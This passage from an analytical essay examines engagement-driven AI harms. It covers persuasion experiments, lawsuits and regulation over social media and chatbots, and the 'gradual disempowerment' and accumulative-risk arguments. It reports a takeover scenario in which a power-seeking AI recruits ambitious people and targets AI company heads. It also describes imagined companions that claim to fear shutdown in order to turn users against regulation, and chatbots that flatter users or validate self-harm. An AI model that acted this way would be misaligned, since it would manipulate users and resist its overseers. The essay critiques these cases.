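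One might expect a push because people can also enjoy being persuaded. In the fundraising experiment, participants rated the AI as more enjoyable and more empathetic than the canvassers, and felt they had learned more from it. Training on approval could therefore favour a chatbot that makes many confident claims, even wrong ones. Whatever slant the chatbot happens to have would then influence millions of people in the same direction on subjects where they have no opinion yet.

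Training on users' approval could also favour some messages regardless of the user's politics. Barnes imagined companions that say they fear being modified or shut down, so that their users oppose regulation. One commenter on the essay asked the early language model GPT-3 five times about a bill to restrict chatbots. Two answers supported the bill, two opposed it and one was confused. The commenter argued that if users reward the more moving pleas, training could turn such random answers into a consistent position that the company didn't choose.

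Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that in the American election experiment, chatbots that agreed with people's choice of candidate also slightly strengthened their support. The petition chatbots mainly mobilised people who already agreed, so an assistant that tells users they are right might also make them readier to act. However, unlike the petition chatbots, which asked for a signature, an assistant that merely agrees does not ask users to do anything.

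Approval training alone would probably confirm people's views far more often than it changed them. A strong push in one direction would more likely come from an owner, advertiser or government that uses the trust such training has built.

### Whether rival persuaders cancel out

If every side has a persuasive AI, their efforts might largely cancel out. In the American election experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters by 2.3, so a voter who heard both would have moved much less than one who heard only the pro-Harris chatbot. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and campaigns compete with rich opponents. People also resist persuaders they distrust, which protects them from propaganda but can also stop a chatbot from correcting their mistakes. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive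 abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased.

Opposing persuasion cancels out only if people hear both sides, but most would probably talk to an assistant they already like. Suppose 60% of people use an assistant that moves them 5 points one way, and 40% use one that moves them 5 points the other way. The average moves by only 1 point, but the two groups end up 10 points further apart. Mobilisation doesn't cancel out either, because if both sides persuade their supporters to act, the result may be more conflict.

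Competition would not necessarily favour the truth either. Kokotajlo thought it unlikely that the correct side would win once everyone had powerful tools for argument, because two decades of internet use had not had that effect. In the British experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, so a side with better evidence gained little from it. AI could still leave people better informed if its claims were more accurate than the political material they would otherwise have read. In the debater study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

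Access may also be unequal. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best models, the companies that make them could decide which positions the models will argue for. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much control the companies have. The team asked leading models to argue for 600 claims, including ones promoting conspiracy theories and serious crimes, and many models did so. After the team told Google, the rate of such attempts on extreme topics was over 50 percentage points lower in a newer version of Gemini 2.5. The change was welcome, but a company could make a less welcome one just as quickly, and outsiders might take a long time to notice it in private conversations.

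### Whether slightly superhuman persuasion would be enough

The 2026 essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power would not need mind control. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over states with human powers of persuasion, and an AI with similar skill could find ambitious people, advise many of them at once, and concentrate on those who made progress. The essay cites cases of chatbot delusions as evidence that AI can already take over some people's lives. It also suggests that the heads of AI companies would be the obvious first targets, because their products reach hundreds of millions of people and write much of the world's software.

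There are several objections, some from the essay and some from its readers:

- Societies adapt. People notice a rising power and organise against it, whereas a computer cannot respond to an attack that its makers did not foresee. The essay replies that revolutions still succeed, especially in a crisis, and that AI may cause crises by putting many people out of work.
- Successful dictators may simply have been lucky. The essay answers that an AI could reduce its dependence on luck by backing many people and waiting for years.
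- Evolution has trained humans in persuasion for far longer than in mathematics, so AI may take longer to surpass the best of them.
- Cult leaders use social pressure, drugs and physical presence as well as words. One reader replied that AI can already produce images, sound and video, and could recruit a charismatic human for the rest.
- Seeking power over others is close to a zero-sum game. If AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete and power might be spread more evenly.

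Experiments have found that AI is already slightly superhuman at changing strangers' opinions in text, but this has not given it anything like the influence of a dictator. Its advantage comes from producing more claims than a person can, which may matter less with a political leader who has advisers to check them. But no experiment has tested the effect on a leader who spends hours a day with an assistant, and the advisers might be using the same assistant.

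The delusion cases are weaker evidence than the essay suggests. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude mostly confirmed and elaborated on what users already believed. Recruiting people for a plan would mean leading many people to the same belief and then getting them to cooperate, which is much harder than encouraging each in a different fantasy.

The essay also assumes that the AI wants power. Training on engagement could give a system habits that keep people talking, but there is no evidence that this training has produced a system with a political plan. The more immediate danger is a person who has such a plan and controls an assistant millions of people trust. That person would not need the AI to want power, or to be much more persuasive than it is now.

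## Courts and regulators: how fast engagement harms are corrected

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but developers have left other harms in place for years, and courts and regulators then have to correct them. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives a general reason to expect that they will have enough time. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies gradually. In a talk on the same work, Narayanan describes four stages: researchers find a method, companies build products with it, some people start using them, and organisations eventually change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades in safety-critical and other consequential fields, because institutions and regulators limit the speed.

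They therefore recommend resilience, which means improving a society's ability to notice, absorb and repair harm. They warn that drastic restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to a legal review in Jotwell, their argument does not extend to ordinary regulation of present harms such as misinformation. Engagement harms look like a good case for resilience, since they build up over years and leave people time to respond.

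Critics dispute that slow effects would make AI a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. A more specific reply is that consumer chatbots can spread quickly because no hospital, school or ministry has to adopt them. Facebook took about eight years to reach a billion monthly users, while ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users less than four years after its launch.

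Chatbots have already reached at least one consequential field through casual use. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that casual use is not the same as deep dependence. But hospitals may be slow to adopt AI while their patients are not, so the argument depends on how quickly institutions respond to products that people adopt on their own.

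### The verdicts against Meta

In Los Angeles, lawyers for a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley got around Section 230, the liability shield that ended the Rohingya case, by suing over design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling instead of users' posts. Kaley said the apps had hooked her from a young age and contributed to her depression.

On 25 March 2026, the jury found that Meta and Google's YouTube were negligent in designing and running their platforms, and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. It also found that the companies knew of the risks to minors and failed to warn users, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes this as the first time a jury had treated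 social media apps as defective products.

The jury awarded $6 million, half of it as punishment, and made Meta responsible for 70%. Meta's share is $4.2 million, or about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The precedent matters more than the award because thousands of similar cases are pending, and paying the same amount in 5,000 of them would cost Meta $21 billion. AP (2026) reported that the judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies appealed in July.

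Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Jurors only had to decide whether negligence had substantially harmed Kaley, so their verdict does not settle that question for teenagers in general.

A jury in Santa Fe had found the day before that Meta violated New Mexico's consumer protection law. The state's attorney general had accused the company of misleading the public about the risks its platforms posed to children, including sexual exploitation and harm to their mental health. The jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each of 75,000 violations, or $375 million, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New Mexico court victory puts Meta under mounting legal pressure*.

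In August Bryan Biedscheid, a judge in the same case, ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal claim that states have used against polluters and tobacco companies. He compared the harm to factory pollution that spreads to families, schools and hospitals. Meta must pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment, and follow the court's orders for five years. Engadget's *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million* lists the orders, which include limiting teenagers in New Mexico to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta must also hide "like" counts and pause notifications at night and during school hours.

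But Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay. According to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, he found that such orders could infringe Meta's First Amendment free speech rights, conflict with Section 230 and harm its competitive position. Although he had rejected Section 230 as a defence against the whole claim, it still limited the remedies the state could win. The court could restrict how long teenagers used the product but not how Meta tried to hold their attention. Meta said it would appeal.

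### The settlement with the states

Most other states settled. Twenty-nine of them had sued Meta in October 2023, after newspapers reported in 2021 on the company's internal research. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, reported that the agreement of 26 August 2026 resolved claims by 47 states and ended a trial that had begun the week before. A federal judge approved the agreement the same day. Meta did not admit liability.

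The main terms, set out by the Minnesota Attorney General (2026), limit users aged 13 to 17 to a combined two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, with compulsory pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. The limits last five years. A parent can relax them, and an independent auditor will check compliance, according to the Greek news outlet Anatoli (2026).

The settlement also covers how posts are ranked, which Biedscheid had left alone. Teenagers and their parents can opt out of an algorithmically influenced feed or stop it from being the default, according to the Expert Institute, a company that supplies expert witnesses. A company can agree to terms that a court might not be able to impose. But Meta can still rank posts for engagement for all adults and for every teenager who does not opt out. A time limit reduces how much of the feed a teenager sees but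 does not make the posts less hostile.

Meta owes about $5 billion of the $17 billion only if rivals such as TikTok and YouTube accept comparable restrictions, in which case the daily limit for teenagers also falls to one hour. It must pay the rest, nearly $12 billion, in ten annual payments, each equal to about two days of its 2025 revenue.

This arrangement is relevant to the claim that a firm that gives up engagement will lose users to one that does not. Meta argued that the protections would work only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too, and it agreed to pay billions more if they did. That suggests Meta takes the threat of losing teenagers to its rivals seriously. The arrangement also shows a way around the problem, which is to bind all the competitors to the same rule so that none gains an advantage by refusing the protections.

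### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known chatbot case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who took his own life in February 2024. He had become strongly attached to a character on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, companions and therapists. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot's design caused his death.

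The same month, Kentucky became one of the states suing Character.AI. It alleges that the company designed its products to entice children, putting engagement ahead of their wellbeing, and that its chatbots encouraged self-harm. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that it is unclear how the conversations the state cites came about. Character.AI has said it prioritises users' safety.

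Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes the harm at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

Several more suits followed in October 2026. The parents of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, allege that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into conversations that presented death as freedom, and that OpenAI designs the product to maximise engagement. Two other plaintiffs allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes all three complaints. No court has ruled on these claims.

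The family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, alleges that before her death GPT-4o helped her stop taking her medication and advised her not to tell her doctors. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models treat copyright as a firm limit that users cannot override, but give less force to the guidance on medical advice. If the family is right, OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and chose not to use one for medical advice. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model, which it removed from ChatGPT the day after she died.

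Chatbot cases may be easier to bring than cases about feeds. A chatbot writes its own text, so Section 230's protection for other people's posts applies less clearly. The company also has a record of what the chatbot wrote to the person who came to harm, whereas lawyers suing over a feed have to reconstruct the effect of thousands of posts by strangers. Causation is still hard to prove, because some of these users may already have been in crisis.

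### When the company goes bankrupt

Character.AI shows that a correction can be fragile. It barred minors from its open-ended chatbots in November 2025, while the lawsuits were pending. Ta Nea's *Character.AI* (2026) attributes the company's bankruptcy in October 2026 to high running costs, the risk of further damages and pressure from regulators. The company estimated its assets at $50 million to $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The threat of a billion-dollar verdict deters such a company no more than the threat of one that would take all its assets.

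Forty attorneys general warned the court handling Character.AI's bankruptcy that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). States also objected to the proposed sale of chat histories from 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The court appointed an ombudsman to review the sale and recommend ways to protect users' privacy.

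On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm formed less than three weeks earlier, had won the auction for its platform and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the chief executive says that the new owner is committed to the same safety standards. A lawsuit can drive a company out of business while its product keeps running under a new owner with no track record.

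### Rules aimed at engagement

Legislators can act before a victim sues, and several governments have written rules that deal with engagement more directly. The rules differ in how much of the problem they try to address.

| Rule | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | The largest platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to wellbeing, minors and civic debate, and offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. |
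| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots must make clear that they are not human where users could be misled, and their operators need a procedure for conversations about suicide. Known minors get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. |
| China's measures on human-like AI services, as drafted in December 2025 | Providers may not make dependence a design goal. They must remind users to pause after two hours and get separate consent before training on their conversations. |
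| Australia's minimum age for social media, in force since December 2025 | Platforms must take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. |

The European law comes closest to regulating engagement ranking itself. In February 2026, two years after opening an investigation, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It named notifications, infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender system. The last three are the kinds of features that Biedscheid declined to change in New Mexico. The preliminary finding does not oblige TikTok to change anything, and the company can contest it.

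California's legislators considered something similar for chatbots. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging people to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The enacted law deals mostly with disclosure and emergencies. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that a reply came from an AI did not reduce its effect on their judgment, which is a reason to doubt that disclosure will do much about flattery.

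The Chinese draft applies earlier, during training. If companies need separate consent to train on conversations, they have less data on what keeps people talking. A rule against making dependence a design goal would be harder to enforce, because dependence can emerge without anyone intending it.

The Youth AI Privacy Act is still pending in the US Congress. Like most of the rules and lawsuits so far, it focuses on young people.

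There is little evidence that any of this helps. Australia's online safety regulator reported in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts under the new age limit. But some of those teenagers may have opened new accounts or moved to other services, and the count does not measure whether they are happier. Meta has up to six months to introduce the two-hour limit, so nobody will be able to measure its effect until some time in 2027. The states could learn a lot by requiring Meta to introduce it at different times in different places and publish the results.

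### How long correction took

The length of the delay depends on the starting point. In the table, it runs from a death or public evidence of the harm to a rule or court order that the companies had to obey.

| Harm | Starting point | Binding correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm material in British children's feeds | Molly Russell's death, November 2017 | Child safety duties under the Online Safety Act, July 2025 | 7 years 8 months |
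| Compulsive use of Facebook and Instagram by American teenagers | Press reports on Meta's research, September 2021 | Settlement with the states, August 2026 | 4 years 11 months |
| Hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook | Activists' warnings, 2013 | None from the American courts | 13 years so far |
| Harm to American teenagers from companion chatbots | Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | SB 243, January 2026 | 1 year 10 months |
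| Sexualised conversations between Meta's chatbots and children | Reuters' report, 2025 | New Mexico court order, August 2026 | About 1 year |

Harms from chatbots have been corrected several times faster than harms from feeds, at least where the victims are children. One likely reason is that legislators and lawyers had already learned what to look for during the long fight over feeds. The faster correction is evidence against the claim that societies exposed to engagement-driven products become slower to correct their mistakes.

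The comparison makes the chatbot rules look somewhat better than they are. A reminder every three hours is a much smaller correction than a daily limit, SB 243 covers only one state, and Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico order. The starting points also differ, and chatbots may have harmed people before anyone reported it.

Faster adoption also means that a given delay exposes more people. Suppose a product gains g users a year from its launch and a correction arrives after D years. The total time that people have spent with the uncorrected product, in user-years, is:

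exposure = g × D² / 2

If a product gains 100 million users a year and its harms take six years to correct, total exposure is 1.8 billion user-years. A product that grows three times as fast reaches that total in about 3.5 years. To limit exposure to the same amount, institutions have to act faster, but less than three times as fast.

The formula treats every year of use alike. A late correction still repairs most of the damage if harm to a user fades once the product improves, but waiting does much more damage if the harm lasts or accumulates with each year of use. Any correction comes too late for a user who has already died. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for harms that are slow, noticeable and reversible, but the cases that reached court fastest involved harms that were noticeable and irreversible.

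### Which harms the law reaches

Nearly all of these corrections began with an identifiable victim, usually a child. Parents can name the person who was hurt, and politicians of both parties want to protect children. Adults have sued too, but mostly over deaths, psychosis or other severe injuries. If a chatbot makes a healthy adult a little too sure they were right in an argument, they have no injury to sue over.

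Damage to public knowledge is even harder to correct. Suppose a feed leaves 200 million people slightly worse informed about an election, and each of them would value that harm at $5. The total is $1 billion, but nobody would go to court over $5, and the most serious harm might be to people who never used the feed.

More than 1,300 American school districts have sued social media companies to recover their share of the wider cost, many of them over the burden of counselling students. Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts’ Lawsuits Over Social Media “Addiction”*, welcomed a California state court's rejection of such claims, arguing that the districts were blaming social media for young people's many overlapping problems. The federal courts let similar claims go further, and Ortutay (2026), in *A school district’s lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs*, reports that Meta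 settled with a Kentucky district in May 2026, shortly before trial. Even these districts were seeking compensation for harm to children.

New Mexico has come closest to punishing diffuse harm, in a separate case against Meta. In September 2026 a jury found that the company had wilfully misled Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech, and counted 43,899,725 violations. The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation would have totalled $219.5 billion, but in October a judge reduced it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Meta objected that the state had not shown that anyone in New Mexico saw, relied on or was harmed by the statements (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The state's attorney general expects Meta to appeal, which could take three or four years.

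A fixed penalty per violation works well against harm spread thinly over millions of people, because the state does not have to prove what each of them lost. But the jury punished Meta for 26 deceptive statements. A company that ranked posts the same way but promised nothing about misinformation would not have been liable under this claim, so the easiest way to comply may be to promise less.

The Digital Services Act covers harm to civic debate and elections, whether or not anyone has deceived users. Regulators would still need evidence that a particular ranking system causes such harm and that a different one would cause less. A company could defend itself by citing the small average effects found in most experiments on feeds.

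Courts also have a good reason to be cautious here. Judges can order a company to switch off notifications at night without deciding which opinions are healthy. If they ordered it to show fewer posts that damage public debate, somebody in government would have to decide which posts those were, and a government that wanted to silence its critics could use the same power.

Governments can avoid this difficulty by regulating what companies measure and disclose. They could require companies to run long experiments on engagement ranking and publish the results, including the effects on knowledge and trust. Governments would not have to decide which posts people see. European law has taken a step in that direction. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to apply for the largest platforms' internal data to study systemic risks.

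## Gradual disempowerment: whether the damage can weaken correction

When courts and regulators corrected engagement harms, they depended on journalists to expose the problem, researchers to measure it and voters to care about it. If engagement-driven products made these people worse at these tasks, harm could build up faster than societies repaired it and eventually become permanent. This is the strongest argument that engagement-driven misalignment could end in an existential catastrophe.

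*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over their societies even if no AI tried to take power. Much of the argument is about AI replacing human workers, so it matters how much of the conclusion follows from engagement-driven misalignment alone.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly produce results that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
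2. Two things keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human work and thought.
3. As AI does more of the work and thinking, people lose both kinds of influence, and the results may drift away from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
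5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

Kulveit's essay *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* condenses the core argument to the claim that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful to its economies, states and cultures. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. Governments funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

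David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He contrasted Saudi Arabia, where oil pays for comfortable jobs but people have little political freedom, with Norway, which was already a strong democracy and shared its oil wealth. So a state that no longer needs its citizens' work may still treat them well if its institutions are sound when the change comes. Engagement-driven products could weaken those institutions years before AI replaces most workers.

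*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the framework assumes societies now serve people well enough to keep their means of correction working. If they don't, remedies that rely on those means may fail. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that people have some influence over present systems and could lose it, not that those systems are just or satisfy everyone.

### Why harmful ideas have had limits

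The part of the argument closest to engagement concerns culture, which Kulveit and colleagues define broadly as beliefs, practices, values, art and media. In their account, ideas spread and compete somewhat as organisms do. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they help people. Others spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or through coercion.

Until now, both kinds have needed living people to carry them. An idea that badly harmed the group holding it tended to disappear when that group lost out to others. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and has not survived. This limit is loose. It makes the most self-destructive ideas unlikely to last, but some ideologies have led people to commit genocide and lasted long enough to do it again.

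AI could loosen the limit further because it can make culture, pass it on and select what survives. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Conversations that users shared and newspaper articles about Sydney became training data for later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and developers now usually train their models to avoid it. But it spread partly because language models reproduce it easily, and they can do that whether or not it is good for people.

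A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this could keep a harmful idea alive. Suppose each believer recruits 0.1 new believers a year, and 30% of believers die or give up the idea each year. Their number shrinks by 20% a year and the idea dies out. If chatbots bring in another 1,000 believers every year, however many there already are, the number N settles where losses equal gains:

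0.3N = 0.1N + 1,000, so N = 5,000

The idea now loses 1,500 believers a year and never dies out, because chatbots keep replacing them.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change, even if it still tries only to please people. Companies already use A/B tests and recommendation algorithms to make content more addictive, and AI could search through far more possibilities. It might find more compelling conspiracy theories or more divisive political stories, and it could displace customs that have kept societies stable for centuries. People would also have less time to develop what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", such as the wariness of spam and online radicalisation that many have learned.

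Of the points in this argument, the one about antibodies, a society's learned defenses against manipulation, bears most directly on correction. A society may be able to learn from each new kind of manipulation and still fall behind if new kinds arrive faster than it learns. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate either speed. The persuasion experiments give some reason not to overestimate the power of AI-made culture, since most of a chatbot's effect on opinions faded within months.

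### What engagement explains and what it does not

Engagement-driven misalignment is a clear case of the fourth claim. Platforms already earn money from some things that harm people, and AI can help them do so more effectively. Duvenaud's example is clickbait videos, which get more views than educational ones even though viewers regret watching them and producers know they are poor. Giving every producer an obedient AI would not change what the market rewards.

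Engagement also makes the fifth claim more plausible, because a misinformed or divided public is less able to control its government. None of this requires AI to replace human labour.

The sixth claim is different because a company that makes money from engagement needs living users with time to spend and money for its advertisers. It might not notice losing 1,500 people out of a billion, but it would notice losing a tenth of its market. Workers with poor judgment could still strike, and a government that ignored them would still need their taxes. Engagement alone could therefore leave a society angrier and more foolish for a long time, but companies and governments would still need people, which limits how badly things can go.

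That limit disappears only if AI can do the work that people do now. In the extreme version of the cultural argument, AI systems also become the main audience for culture, so ideas can spread among them regardless of what happens to people. Engagement explains little of this, because it measures what people use.

Most of the conclusion therefore depends on AI replacing human labour and thought. The arguments about the economy and the state would be almost unchanged without engagement-driven misalignment. If AI did not replace labour, engagement-driven misalignment would still do serious damage, but there would be little reason to expect people to lose control for good. It might add to the risk by making people worse at collective decisions in the years when they must decide who will own and control AI.

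Engagement might do lasting damage alone in one case, if the same few products shaped culture everywhere and left no healthier society to copy. Duvenaud, citing the economist Robin Hanson, says that competition between groups already limits bad culture less than it used to, because societies are richer and increasingly share one global culture. But countries still differ a great deal after a few decades of shared apps, as their rules on social media show.

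### Accumulated damage and a final shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another route to permanent loss. Its accumulative hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions could weaken a society's resilience until some further event causes a collapse from which the society cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total. Most other accounts of existential risk from AI involve a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system taking control.

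She argues that AI first causes local problems in several places, which then spread through the links between economic, political and military systems. The problems amplify one another, for example when one system acts on another's mistakes. Eventually the systems as a whole pass a threshold, after which a modest shock can change them abruptly. As this happens, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new problem is more likely to add to the existing ones.

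Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, AI assistants and recommender systems put constant, personalised pressure on people's beliefs. Fabricated messages are so convincing that people doubt even their friends, and governments watch everyone. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared.

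Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash and riots begin. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to cooperate, governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, manipulation and the loss of trust stop people from recovering. Engagement-driven misalignment could contribute to both, but it does not explain the cyberattack, the surveillance or the unemployment. It is therefore an existential risk factor in this scenario.

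Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse would spread, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent, since trade and daily life recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Connections also let less affected countries help the others, so the scenario requires damage that is both worldwide and deep enough that nobody can help.

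### A model of repair

A small model can show what the disagreement is about. Its numbers are invented, and neither Kulveit and colleagues nor Kasirzadeh uses it. Let D be the damage to a society's ability to find and fix its mistakes, from 0 (none) to 100 (total loss). New damage arrives at a steady rate, and each year the society repairs some of what has built up.

If it always repairs 40% of the damage a year, and 12 points of new damage arrive each year, D rises until repair catches up:

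0.4 × D = 12, so D = 30

The society is worse off than before, but stable. Now suppose that damage also weakens the people and institutions that do the repairs:

repair = 0.4 × D × (1 − D/100)

| Damage (D) | Yearly repair at a constant 40% | Yearly repair if damage weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.4 |
| 50 | 20 | 10 |
| 70 | 28 | 8.4 |
| 90 | 36 | 3.6 |

Weakened repair never exceeds 10 points a year. If 6 points of new damage arrive each year, D still settles near 18, but if a shock pushes D above about 82, repair falls below 6 points and the damage grows until it is total. If 12 points arrive each year, repair is always too small to offset them, and D never settles.

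Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles the case with a shock, except that earlier damage has already used up much of the safety margin. Kulveit and colleagues' argument resembles the case with no resting point, because they expect the pressure to replace people to exceed what societies can undo, even without a crisis.

The model also shows why waiting for clear evidence could be risky. With 12 points of new damage a year, D is 16.5 after two years if repair is constant and 17.3 if damage weakens it. No realistic measurement of something like public trust could distinguish these. In the runaway case, D takes about 26 years to reach 100. Its rise slows from 12 points a year at the start to 2 points a year around the halfway mark, then speeds up again. An observer in the twelfth year might reasonably conclude that the problem was levelling off.

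In this model, a society can recover even from severe damage. With damage at 90, it still repairs 3.6 points a year, so it would slowly recover if it cut new damage below that rate. But it would have to do so through the same courts, legislatures and press that the damage has weakened.

None of this shows that real societies behave like the second formula. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to build and test models of when self-correction fails, and to find early warning signs. Some kinds of damage may improve repair for a while. A scandal can bring a newspaper more readers and lead legislators to give a regulator more money, and the leaks about Facebook and Instagram strengthened the campaign to protect teenagers.

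### From individual judgment to institutions

Harm to individual users can make society's mistakes harder to correct only if it affects the institutions that correct them. Sharma and colleagues suggest how this could happen in their study of Claude conversations. Two of them, Raymond Douglas and Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea.

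They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems acting alone. Some of these teams may produce work that does not reflect what their human members value. If these teams are still faster or cheaper, they will replace people who work without AI, and more of the economy and culture will drift away from human values. For example, a newspaper whose editors let an assistant choose the stories might publish more and drive out a rival whose editors choose the stories themselves.

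Sharma and colleagues also argue that distortions compound within one person's life. Someone who leaves a partner or a job because of a false belief then lives in circumstances the belief created. Over time, they may move further from the life they would have chosen and not notice.

Both suggestions are plausible, but the study tested neither. It looked at single conversations, and it defined disempowerment by what happens to people rather than by the abilities they lose. Under this definition, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS is not disempowered. The definition is sensible for a study of users, but even a large rise in the study's measures would not show that people had become less able to correct mistakes.

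Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions could lose that ability. Once AI systems allocate resources, human deliberation looks like a wasteful delay, so institutions have a reason to remove it. People who no longer make such decisions get worse at making them, which gives institutions a reason to delegate even more. Eventually nobody can effectively challenge what the systems do.

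This argument is theoretical and concerns AI much more capable than today's. It is strongest where mistakes are hard to see. If a hospital cut its doctors out of decisions and patients were injured, it would have good reason to bring them back, but an electoral authority that left complaints to software might never learn which ones the software had wrongly rejected.

### Whether people could respond as problems emerge

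Tom Davidson, who studies the risk that people will use AI to seize power, gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved the technical problem of aligning AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Duvenaud, who is far more pessimistic, puts the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of the interview. Davidson compared particular scenarios and did not give an overall probability, so the two estimates are not direct opposites.

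Davidson asks why people would be unable to deal with gradual disempowerment as it happens. A coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but a slow process would give people time to study the problem and use better AI to solve it. If it threatened everyone, they would all have a strong reason to stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that seeing a problem is not enough, because people who resist the pressure to use AI lose out to those who give in. Duvenaud compares this to a world war that everyone sees coming but nobody manages to prevent. One of the co-authors adds, in a discussion under Davidson's essay, that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that keeps them rich and powerful for a century, after which their AI takes over.

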